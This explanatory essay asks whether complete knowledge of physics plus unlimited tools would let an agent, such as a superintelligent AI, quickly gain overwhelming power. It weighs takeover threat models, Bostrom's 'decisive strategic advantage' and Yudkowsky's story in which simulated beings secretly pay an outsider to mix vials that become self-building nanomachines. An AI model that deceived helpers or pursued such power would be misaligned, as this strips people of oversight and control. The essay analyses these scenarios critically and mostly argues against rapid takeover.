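# Could complete knowledge of physical law and unlimited tools bring great power quickly?

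## The question and its parts

Several thought experiments in physics, philosophy and the study of artificial intelligence (AI) feature an agent that knows every law of physics and can perform any operation those laws allow. The agent may be a machine, a civilisation or an idealised reasoner with no body. Physicists have used such agents to work out what a finished theory would let anyone predict. Writers on AI have used them to argue that a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, would soon outmatch everyone else. In its simplest form, the question is how soon an agent with this knowledge and ability could outmatch everyone else.

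Knowing the laws of physics covers less than it seems to, while being able to perform any operation covers much more. A short answer is still appealing because everything people have built obeys physical law. Engineers spend much of their time finding out by trial which designs work, and an agent that knew the laws completely might skip the trials.

### The laws and the state

To predict a shot, a billiard player needs to know both the laws, which are the rules by which any physical system changes, and the state, which is the actual arrangement of a system at a given time. If she has mastered mechanics, she knows how balls roll, how they rebound from a cushion and how much speed they lose to the cloth. But the positions of the balls are part of the state, which somebody has to measure. If someone throws a sheet over the table, she has to lift it to see which ball lies nearest the corner pocket.

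The physicist Eugene Wigner regarded this division as a way for people to cope with a world too complicated to understand as a whole. "The complications are called initial conditions; the domain of regularities, laws of nature," he wrote (reprinted in Brading and Castellani 2003, *Classic texts*), and he returned to the subject in his Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963). Initial conditions are the state at the moment when a prediction starts. Wigner thought the division works partly because a fairly small set of initial conditions often contains everything relevant to the events of interest. For a billiard shot, the set is a few positions, a speed and a direction, but such a small set is much harder to identify for a war or a stock market.

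James Hartle, in *Theories of Everything and Hawking’s Wave Function of the Universe*, a lecture for Stephen Hawking's sixtieth birthday, gave rough figures for how much space it would take to record the laws of physics and to describe the universe. The fundamental laws, together with the ten or so textbooks a student needs to understand them, would take up 10 or 20 megabytes, which fits on one compact disc. A fairly coarse description of the visible universe at a single moment would need about 10⁸¹ discs, more than could be made from all its planets, stars and galaxies. Laws are short because they cover only what every system has in common. A cat, a cannonball and an economics textbook fall with the same acceleration, but someone who knows this still knows very little about any of them. Hartle's colleague Murray Gell-Mann used to ask him, "If you know the wave function of the universe, why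 aren't you rich?" (A wave function is the complete quantum description of a system.) Hartle's answer is that a finished theory would give a probability that the London stock index rises tomorrow, but it would very likely be 50 per cent.

Much of what an ambitious agent would want to know concerns the particular state of the world rather than physical law. Cats behave alike because they share ancestors, whose history depended on chance events that Gell-Mann called frozen accidents. Hartle makes the same point about the regularities in psychology and economics, which obey physics but almost never follow from physics alone. Where a country keeps its missiles and who can authorise a bank transfer are also facts of this kind.

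Complete knowledge of physical law may also be worth less than it sounds because people largely have it already. *Contra EY*, an online essay, disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of how a machine could seize power. Yudkowsky is a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. According to one reply to the essay, physicists already know the relevant laws for anything such a machine would need. If that is right, complete knowledge of the laws adds little of practical use to what is in a good university library. The agent's advantage would have to come from computing consequences that nobody else can compute, or from better measurements and tools.

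### Three readings of "unlimited tools"

On the most generous reading, the agent can do anything physics permits. Its ideal tool is the universal constructor, an imagined machine that can build anything in a wide class of objects, including itself, when given a description. An agent with this tool would hardly need to be clever. Physics permits the removal of every rival's weapons, so an agent that can do anything physics permits can remove them. This reading comes close to assuming its conclusion, though some limits would still reduce the agent's power slightly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of what might follow human-level AI, notes that no signal can outrun light, that some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy, and that building things takes time. The agent would also have to find the weapons.

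On a stricter reading, the agent gets only the best equipment that exists today. It might have a chip factory, a particle accelerator and a laboratory that synthesises DNA, and it would have to make every improved tool with these. Vinding observes in *When Machines Improve Machines* that the most advanced tools have always been produced with the whole existing set of tools, and that even the largest technology companies are a small part of the world economy and depend on it entirely. One superb laboratory would therefore help less than it appears to, because its reagents, spare parts and electricity come from elsewhere. Anyone who adopts this reading should specify whether the agent gets the laboratory alone or its suppliers as well.

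On the strictest reading, the agent has only what it can ask or pay other people to do. *Contra EY* treats this as the main obstacle for an AI without machines of its own, because its physical research would depend on imperfect human hands however fast it thought. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess or theorem proving, but that making sense of the wider world takes microscopes, satellites, robots and the collective activity of many people, which no AI could manage alone. This objection is strong against an agent with no instruments but weaker against one that already has laboratories and robots, since it is then an open question how much the human part of the work still matters.

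Yudkowsky's own story *That Alien Message* (2008) begins from the strictest reading. Its protagonists live inside a simulation run by slower, less intelligent beings. At first they rely on an outsider for physical work, paying him to mix some vials that arrive by post without telling him what they are for. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better ones, and the protagonists then have tools of their own.

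The interesting part of the argument is how an agent gets from weak tools to strong ones. An agent with ordinary laboratories or hired help has to use its knowledge to acquire something close to the tools of the generous reading before other people notice, copy it or interfere. If the agent has those tools from the start, its knowledge isn't needed to explain how it got them.

### How much power, and how soon

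Outsized power is the ability to get one's way against the combined resistance of everyone else. It depends on the opposition, so an agent can have it in one world and lack it in another. A single modern warship would have had it at sea in 1700, until it ran out of fuel or shells. Reasoning ability alone does not guarantee it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game, as a perfect chess player might if they had to start without a queen.

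The capabilities of the agent's rivals also change. Genewein and colleagues face this problem when they define superintelligence by reference to human performance, because better technology makes people more capable. They fix the comparison by requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A fixed comparison is reasonable for measuring intelligence but not power, since real rivals would use whatever technology they had at the time, including any of the agent's inventions they had managed to copy.

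"Rapid" here means anything from days to a few years, which is looser than the usage in much of the literature on AI. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, collects some of the standard definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 of a "fast takeoff", an AI's climb to superintelligence, within minutes, hours or days; Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of weeks or less. Luuk counts minutes to a couple of weeks as fast and months to years as slow. An agent that overtook the world in eighteen months would be slow by that standard, though it might well seem fast compared with the time governments take to develop a major weapon.

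Whether such a rise is possible is a separate question from whether it would happen soon. A machine that no physical law forbids could still take a long time to build, so slow progress in the laboratory is not evidence that it cannot exist. Genewein and colleagues list several absolute limits, including the speed of light and the energy cost of computing, but concede that the list does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

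The factors that affect "soon" are mostly more mundane. The same authors write that the world runs in real time, so an experiment on an organism or an economy can't be rushed unless someone can simulate the thing accurately. Ord estimates that one round of improvement in AI research might take anywhere from seconds (adjusting the software that surrounds a model) to decades (designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that makes the finest computer chips). Both kinds of improvement may be possible. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects something similar of science in general. In a footnote that one commenter quotes in a discussion of his *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI will keep getting smarter quickly, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect.

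### Six steps from physics to power

An agent has to complete six steps to turn complete knowledge of physical law into great power quickly. Several of these steps are associated with well-known thought experiments.

1. Learn the laws and the relevant facts. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky has a civilisation of geniuses work out the physics of an alien universe from a handful of pictures.
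2. Predict what physical systems will do. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814 an intelligence that knows every force and every position at one instant, and for which nothing in the future or the past is uncertain.
3. Design something that will work. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better still, and so leave human intelligence far behind.
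4. Build the first device and test it. John von Neumann's universal constructor, which Arthur Burks brought into print in 1966, is the ideal case of a machine that can build from any suitable description.
5. Grow from one device to an industry. *The Industrial Explosion* pictures robot factories that build more and better robot factories, on the ground that becoming very smart would not be enough to transform the world quickly.
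6. Overtake rivals who can watch, imitate and resist. Bostrom's term for success here is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely.

The argument needs every step to succeed, so it is weaker than its most plausible step. If each of the six steps had an independent 80% chance of success, all six would succeed about one time in four. This figure is not an estimate, because real steps are not independent and an agent whose first device fails can try another. The total time is the sum of the time each step takes, so speeding up the quick steps hardly matters. An agent that thought infinitely fast would finish predicting and designing at once, but would still have to wait for its factory.

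The sharpest disagreement is over whether the third step can make the fourth unnecessary. The reply to *Contra EY* argues that an AI with perfect simulations of physical systems would need no real-world experiments, but that below some high threshold of accuracy it would need people to run them, on human timescales. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues firmly that experiments are needed. It says that building a self-copying robot of molecular size, for example, would take high-quality laboratories, a series of prototypes and detailed reports of how each one failed. Neither source reports measurements to support its argument. The answer depends on how accurately anyone can compute the behaviour of an untried machine, and it may well differ from one machine to the next.

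### Intelligence, knowledge and control

The idea of an all-knowing, all-capable agent combines several advantages that a system could have separately. Luuk distinguishes intelligence, knowledge and control. Intelligence is skill at picking hypotheses. If two systems have the same information and computing budget, the more intelligent one proposes hypotheses that survive testing more often. Knowledge is the stock of tested facts that a system can access without running new experiments or gaining new permissions. Control is the set of actions a system can carry out, given its tools, physical access and authority.

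Luuk's example of the first without the second is Archimedes, who was surely a match for later geniuses but had no chance of discovering relativity. He lacked algebraic notation, calculus, centuries of planetary observations and the measurements of light that prompted Einstein's theory. As examples of control without much of either, Luuk gives leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and used it to do enormous harm.

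Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) between 0 and 1 and writes an agent's competence, its capacity to affect the world, as IKC + KC + C. The terms represent what the agent achieves by discovery, by following known procedures, and through access alone. Every term includes control, so an agent that cannot act has no effect, however intelligent it is. If knowledge and control are both 0.1, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 lifts the total from 0.11 to 0.12, whereas doubling control with intelligence still at 0 lifts it to 0.22. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not evidence about real agents. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device and chose products because they are the simplest expressions that equal zero when a necessary ingredient is missing.

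Even as bookkeeping, it shows that the original thought experiment gets its force mainly from the unlimited tools. On the generous reading, they put control at 1 by definition, so the total is already 1 even for an agent that knows nothing and cannot think. Complete knowledge of the laws contributes much less, because Luuk counts only knowledge that an agent can act on for the task in hand, and most of that concerns the state. The agent has the theory that Archimedes lacked but may still lack the observations he would have needed.

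For an agent that starts with ordinary tools, the most important question is whether intelligence can raise the other two scores over time, and the sum leaves this out. Luuk addresses it with a separate chain of conditions, explored partly through simulations. The chain assumes that a superintelligence already exists. The superintelligence must have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, convert that knowledge quickly into control, and then misuse that control. The chain treats building and growing as part of converting knowledge into control rather than as separate steps, though they could take up most of the time for an agent that needs new machines.

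## How much data an ideal reasoner needs to find the laws

An agent that starts with complete knowledge of physical law skips work that took people several centuries. One defence of granting it this knowledge is that a good enough mind would find the laws almost at once from very little data, so the head start would be small. The best-known argument for this is the first half of *That Alien Message*, where Yudkowsky uses a story to make a claim about evidence.

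### Pictures from the stars

In the story, genetic selection has raised the average IQ to 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Some of the stars start to change brightness, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. These stars are scattered across the galaxy, yet the changes reach Earth at a rate of exactly one per second. Astronomers record each change as a binary digit, or bit.

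The sequence is highly repetitive. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, and after 16,384 bits, a little under five hours, the pattern roughly begins to repeat. People infer that they are receiving a grid with 512 cells per row, each cell holding four 8-bit numbers, rather like a picture in four colours. The flickering stops after 256 rows. By then, 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, have arrived over a month and a half.

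After years of analysis, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three of the dimensions behave differently from the other two. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under a fixed local rule. To avoid fooling themselves, researchers occasionally show bright students only the first 32 rows and test their models on the other 224. Everyone regards complicated models fitted to the whole grid as probably worthless.

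A second picture comes ten years later. Its first 128 bits are enough to reject the automaton theory, because they fit small motions of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The two theories made different predictions about these bits, so 128 of them could settle a question that the previous four million had left open. The third picture contains information about accelerations and forces a major revision of the equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected, so most of what the pictures reveal about physics is in the first three.

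Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. He imagines a superintelligence that watches a webcam and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. By the third frame of a falling apple, he writes, it would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He adds that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

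The people in the story have advantages that the webcam viewer lacks. They spend ten years on each frame, and they have already worked out the physics of one universe, so they know what a physical theory looks like. Yudkowsky partly answers this worry by arguing that mathematicians who had never seen anything accelerate would still have invented calculus, and by noting that Bernhard Riemann worked out curved geometries before Einstein used them. It is therefore plausible that an isolated mind would have the right mathematics. Whether three frames would lead it to pick out the right piece is a matter of probability.

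### Counting bits

A Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a prior probability, then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted what it sees. Suppose each hypothesis makes a definite prediction of the next bit, and hypotheses with a total probability of *p* predict a 1 while the rest predict a 0. The reasoner then gives a 1 probability *p*, and seeing it would eliminate hypotheses with a total probability of 1 − *p*. It gives a 0 probability 1 − *p*, and seeing it would eliminate hypotheses with a total probability of *p*. The share it expects to eliminate is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. A surprising bit can eliminate much more, but the reasoner can't count on getting one.

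A theory with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 10³⁰¹, needs about 1,000 bits of evidence to reach even odds if each bit halves the probability of its rivals. The first picture in the story has about four thousand times as many bits. Some are redundant and add no information, but if neighbouring cells kept differing in about 7 places out of 32, compressing the picture with a crude code based on that likeness alone would still leave some three million bits. By this count there is plenty of data, although most of those bits describe where the objects are (the state) and only a few bear on the laws.

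Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, bases prior probabilities on simplicity. It treats every computer program as a possible source of the data and gives a program *K* bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A theory with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is then a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the data and uses the rest to predict what comes next.

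Such a reasoner would learn fast. If it always predicts whichever bit has more weight behind it, every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The program that generates the data is never eliminated, so the total weight can't fall below that program's 2⁻ᴷ and can halve at most *K* times. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the reasoner would make at most 1,000 wrong predictions, however long it watched. Genewein and colleagues describe the general result that Solomonoff induction has the lowest total prediction error of any method, averaged over all computable environments.

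No computer can carry out the method, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce an output. Testing programs by brute force wouldn't get far either. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe had tested a billion programs a second since the Big Bang, they would by now have covered the programs up to about 354 bits long. Any real reasoner has to use shortcuts, and the guarantee doesn't cover those. Yudkowsky uses the method only as an upper bound. He says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to it.

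The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and Genewein and colleagues caution that this may matter in practice. Theorists often dismiss it because a translator of fixed length converts any language into any other, and with unlimited data that extra length hardly matters. After three frames it certainly could matter, because a translator of a few hundred bits would be about as long as some estimates of the laws themselves.

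The method's guarantee covers only predictions of the data, but in the apple story the reasoner must also identify the laws behind the data. Once a short program predicts the apple's fall to the nearest pixel, the reasoner stops making mistakes, and more frames of the same kind give it no reason to look for deeper laws.

### Three frames of an apple

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, presses this point in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The essay takes Yudkowsky's claim in a stronger sense than his wording requires. On this reading, three frames should put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the list, and one frame of an apple with one of grass should make general relativity fairly likely. titotal's reason for the stronger reading is that merely writing an equation down is no achievement. A monkey at a typewriter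 could do it.

Much of the story holds up despite the criticism. titotal accepts that the laws are short and that the first frame rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. Two frames of a slowly turning apple could reveal a third dimension, because marks near the middle of the red patch shift further than marks near its edge, and some marks disappear on one side while others appear on the other. A third frame could reveal acceleration. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, and frame 2,001 contains almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not. Better equipment doesn't necessarily help either, since even a 400-megapixel camera records very little with its lens cap on.

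Under Newton's law of gravitation, all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two falling apples is too weak to see, so they seem to be evidence against the law. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the mutual pull is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which accelerates each by 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times smaller, apparently because titotal didn't divide by the mass.) In ten seconds each apple would move just over a nanometre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, but this took a deliberate experiment with a 160 kg ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

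A viewer who sees things accelerate downwards could explain this more simply than Newton did. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. It also requires the force to weaken with the square of the distance, which the webcam cannot show. Gravity strengthens slightly as the apple nears the Earth, but over a one-metre fall this moves the apple only about 50 nanometres further, or one twenty-thousandth of a pixel if a pixel covers a millimetre.

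General relativity is even harder to detect. At the Earth's surface, its correction to Newtonian gravity is of the order of *GM*/(*rc*²), or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. Over a one-metre fall, the correction is about 0.7 nanometres, roughly a million times smaller than the one-millimetre pixel. Three webcam frames span only about a fifteenth of a second. An apple falls two centimetres from rest in that time, so by the third frame the correction is smaller than an atom.

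Averaging would not solve the viewer's problem. Random error varies inversely with the square root of the number of measurements, so reducing it to the size of the one-metre correction would take about two trillion independent drops, all free of systematic error. Even then, the correction would look like a tiny change in the apple's acceleration, and the viewer has no independent value to compare it with. Astronomers found clearer evidence where the effect builds up or gravity is stronger. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

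These numbers show that the frames could not confirm general relativity over Newton's theory. Whether the frames could raise it as a hypothesis is a separate question, and a strange one to ask of Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable theory before it sees any data. The claim that they could is interesting only if general relativity ranks high enough for a reasoner with limited time to consider it.

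One commenter on titotal's essay defends this weaker claim. General relativity predicts nearly the same everyday forces as Newton's theory, so everyday observations don't favour either, and the ranking depends on which is simpler. The commenter suspects that the two are comparably simple to a mind as comfortable with curved spaces as people are with flat ones. titotal replies that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and is much easier to compute. Solomonoff's prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so ease of computation doesn't affect the ranking. The number of symbols does, but it depends on whether flat space is assumed or has to be specified too.

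Nobody in the exchange worked out the two lengths, and the answer depends heavily on them. If general relativity takes 10 bits more than Newton's theory, it starts with about a thousandth of the probability of Newton's theory and stays there, because the frames can't distinguish the two. That might well count as "under direct consideration". If it takes 100 bits more, the ratio is about 1 in 10³⁰. The two sides agreed that general relativity becomes much more natural to someone who already has good evidence for special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time without gravity, but three frames of an apple don't provide that evidence.

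Other defenders argue that titotal overlooks clues outside the apple's motion. Shadows show where the light comes from, and coloured fringes show how the lens bends it. Apples and grass depend on chemistry, which a purely Newtonian world could not support. Somebody also built a camera and chose to show its pictures to a machine, so the laws must allow beings who can do this to exist. Another commenter points out that Gottfried Leibniz objected to Newton's absolute space on principle, without new data, and that Einstein was confident of general relativity before observations confirmed it.

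These are fair points about what a picture may contain, but several depend on knowledge the viewer doesn't yet have. A full spectrum of the light might lead towards quantum theory, but a webcam records only three colour totals, through filters the viewer knows nothing about. titotal also reveals that both of the essay's sample pictures are computer graphics, made without simulating gravity. A viewer who inferred general relativity from them would be wrong about how they were made. A defender can reply that a simulated apple is still evidence of a world containing simulators, though the viewer would learn little from that about how gravity works there.

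The dispute is eventually about what a hypothesis has to include. One commenter cites an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits. But a program that reproduces the frames must also specify the Earth, the apple and the camera, together with what another commenter calls bridge rules, which translate the state of a universe into what the observer sees. These could easily take more bits than the laws. If so, the simplest complete account of the frames might combine more complicated laws with simpler bridge rules, and the reasoner would then choose neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. A defender of the claim guesses that the bridge rules would fit into about a megabyte and that a gigabyte of video of an apple falling in a forest might be enough. That is about half a minute of uncompressed footage from a basic webcam, which is well over three frames but still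 remarkably little if the guess is right.

An agent with a library can look up the laws, but the same limit applies to facts about the state of the world, such as a rival's plans. To learn those facts, the agent needs observations that would have been different if the facts were different, no matter how well it reasons.

### A library that stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that gives the reasoner far more information. He would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal). He intends it to show whether a machine has the full range of human cognitive abilities.

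By 1911, Riemann's geometry, special relativity and the unexplained part of Mercury's motion were all in print. Einstein had also published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A machine that derived general relativity from this material would match Einstein from roughly his own starting point, which would be impressive but much easier than deriving the theory from a falling apple.

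Today's leading models cannot take the test, because their training data contain the answer, which is hard to hide. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a fairly small model, with 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), had to pick which of two candidate theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the episodes kept their real names. With the names disguised, it scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Relativity was the exception, at 100% in every condition, because the model could recognise the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) even when the symbols around it were renamed.

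A fair test therefore needs a model trained only on old texts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made one called Machina Mirabilis from writing before 1900. According to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, it has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Hla gave it observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. 张 (2026) describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, drawing on a report in *Nature*. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible period prose with little grasp of how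 the phenomena were related.

Even the good answer depended partly on hindsight. Hla's model page, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes a version that he trained to reason about observations that contradict the older physics, using reinforcement learning that rewarded successful answers. Those observations have to be chosen by someone who knows what physicists later discovered. A physicist in 1900 had a long list of unexplained results and no way of knowing which ones would overturn the older physics.

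Collections of old texts can also contain later material. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on material from before 1931, and Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Hassabis's 1911 question among their research aims. But 张 reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because archives misdate documents and digitisation mixes in later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two checks for this problem, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The first tests whether a model can recall events from after its cutoff, which would probably mean that later text had got in. The second measures how many bits per byte the model needs to encode a description of each event, a measure of surprise. For the historical models tested, surprise starts to rise around the cutoff and reaches a higher level afterwards, as it should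 if most of the later material is absent.

The failures so far are weak evidence about what a stronger system could do. These models are tiny by current standards, and it may be impossible to build a large one in the same way, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what leading models train on. A more telling result comes from a model that had plenty of clean data. 张 writes that Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. It learned something about the orbits, but it came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. An ideal reasoner would have favoured a single law, since one short program that covers every system is simpler than a separate program for each.

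Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the problem is structural because language models, though good at generalising from data and increasingly good at deduction, lack a mechanism for abduction, the invention of a new explanation. Zahavy points out that Einstein had very few relevant observations, so compressing data cannot explain his success. But his success could equally support Yudkowsky, because it shows that a mind with good enough prior ideas needs very little data. The claim of a structural barrier has also looked weaker since May 2026, when an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called the disproof a real conceptual advance but noted that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

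*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another test, in which researchers would invent artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether a system could find them. This avoids the problem of old texts because no existing text contains the answers. The researchers could also supply as much data as they like. If systems succeeded there but still made no comparable advance in real physics, the obstacle might be that the remaining physics is too complicated or too hard to test by experiment.

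## Why knowing the laws is not knowing the future

An agent that knows the physical laws, whether it discovered them or read them, still has to predict what particular systems will do. The classic picture of perfect prediction comes from Laplace, who gave his imaginary predictor much more than the laws.

### Laplace's intelligence

Laplace imagined an intelligence with three things: knowledge of all the forces at work in nature, knowledge of the exact situation of every object at one instant, and a mind vast enough to analyse this information. With all three, it could foresee everything. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, cite this idea as one reason people expect a superintelligence to excel at everything. If the world is that predictable, a clever enough mind should be able to exploit it.

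The prediction requires knowledge of the forces, knowledge of the positions (and the speeds, which Newton's mechanics also requires), and the power of analysis. Without the forces, the intelligence would have a complete inventory of the world but couldn't tell what came next. Without the positions and speeds, it would have no starting point for its calculations. Without the power of analysis, it couldn't work out the future from what it knew, just as someone who has just learned the rules of chess can't work out the best opening move. Complete knowledge of physical law supplies the forces. Limits on computing restrict the analysis, and they matter most when an agent tries to design something.

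Laplace didn't expect anyone to match the intelligence he had described. He offered astronomy as a feeble human approximation to it, and wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it. Quantum theory has since replaced many of the certainties in his picture with probabilities. But the need for exact positions makes prediction difficult even in a deterministic universe.

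### How small errors grow

In many systems, a slightly wrong starting point gives a slightly wrong forecast. An astronomer who is a kilometre out about the Moon's position tonight will be only a little out about its position next month. But in a chaotic system, a tiny change can make a very large difference to what the system does later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls this property sensitive dependence.

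In the simplest case, an error of size *d* grows after a time *t* to *d* × *e*^(*kt*), where *e* is about 2.718 and *k* measures how fast errors grow. The time 1/*k*, in which the error becomes *e* times as large, is the growth time. If *D* is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast fails when *d* × *e*^(*kt*) reaches *D*. Solving for the time gives

*t* = (1/*k*) ln(*D*/*d*),

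where ln is the natural logarithm. Because the precision of the measurement sits inside the logarithm, better instruments buy surprisingly little. An agent that measures the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends its forecast by ln(1,000), or about 6.9 growth times. To double the length of a forecast, it has to square the ratio *D*/*d*, which might mean going from a thousand to a million, and then to a trillion to double the length again.

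Heninger (2023) analyses a pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The table is level and frictionless. It has three round discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 centimetres. The ball bounces off a disc as light bounces off a mirror.

Suppose two balls approach a disc of radius *R* on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit it at points where the surface directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this angle, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least 2*d*/*R*. After crossing the gap *L* to the next disc, they are at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d* apart, which is five times as far as before.

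An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres in the ball's position, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 centimetres in 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Someone who located the ball to a tenth of a millimetre could predict just over three bounces. Locating it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine.

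Heninger treats an atom's width as the quantum limit on how exactly a pinball's position can be known, since a more exact position means a less exact speed. This is too pessimistic for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, a rough calculation from the uncertainty principle gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is ten million times smaller. Heninger's conclusion still holds, because the extra precision makes only ten more bounces predictable.

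### Low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some tasks leave a superintelligence little room to outdo people. This can happen because people already do the task almost perfectly, as in noughts and crosses, or because the task is too hard for any mind to do well, which they call a low ceiling. Planning usually depends on prediction, so where chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict, they argue, extra intelligence helps less and less.

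The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details are not. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next June, but past weather records give a reasonable estimate of the chance. Such estimates can also fail, because some chaotic systems drift unpredictably from one pattern of behaviour to another, which changes the odds.

The low limit on prediction can be proved for an idealised system like the pinball table, but it has to be measured for most things an ambitious agent would care about. The weather is the best-measured case.

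Forecasters still have room to improve. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would normally take about a decade. The model now produces 1,000 possible futures for each storm, which forecasters can use to estimate the odds of a dangerous one. The US National Hurricane Center has added the model to some of the blended forecasts it relies on, AFP reports in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The centre's operations chief, Dan Brown, said that individual models' predictions can still change wildly from one run to the next, so specialists have to judge which models to trust.

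Meteorologists have long put the limit of day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to Jule Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later estimates are only slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that starting data ten times better than today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

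The simple formula is too generous here. It assumes that errors grow at a single rate, so every tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, and each improvement adds less time than the one before. As a made-up example, if the first tenfold improvement added two days and each later one added half as much as the one before, infinitely many improvements would add only four days in total.

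Vonich and Hakim nevertheless challenge the two-week figure. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state fed to GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecast matched the weather that followed. The adjusted states cut the error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases adjusted over a longer period, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. Nobody can forecast this way yet, because finding the right starting state required knowledge of the later weather. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. They cut the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, a different AI model.

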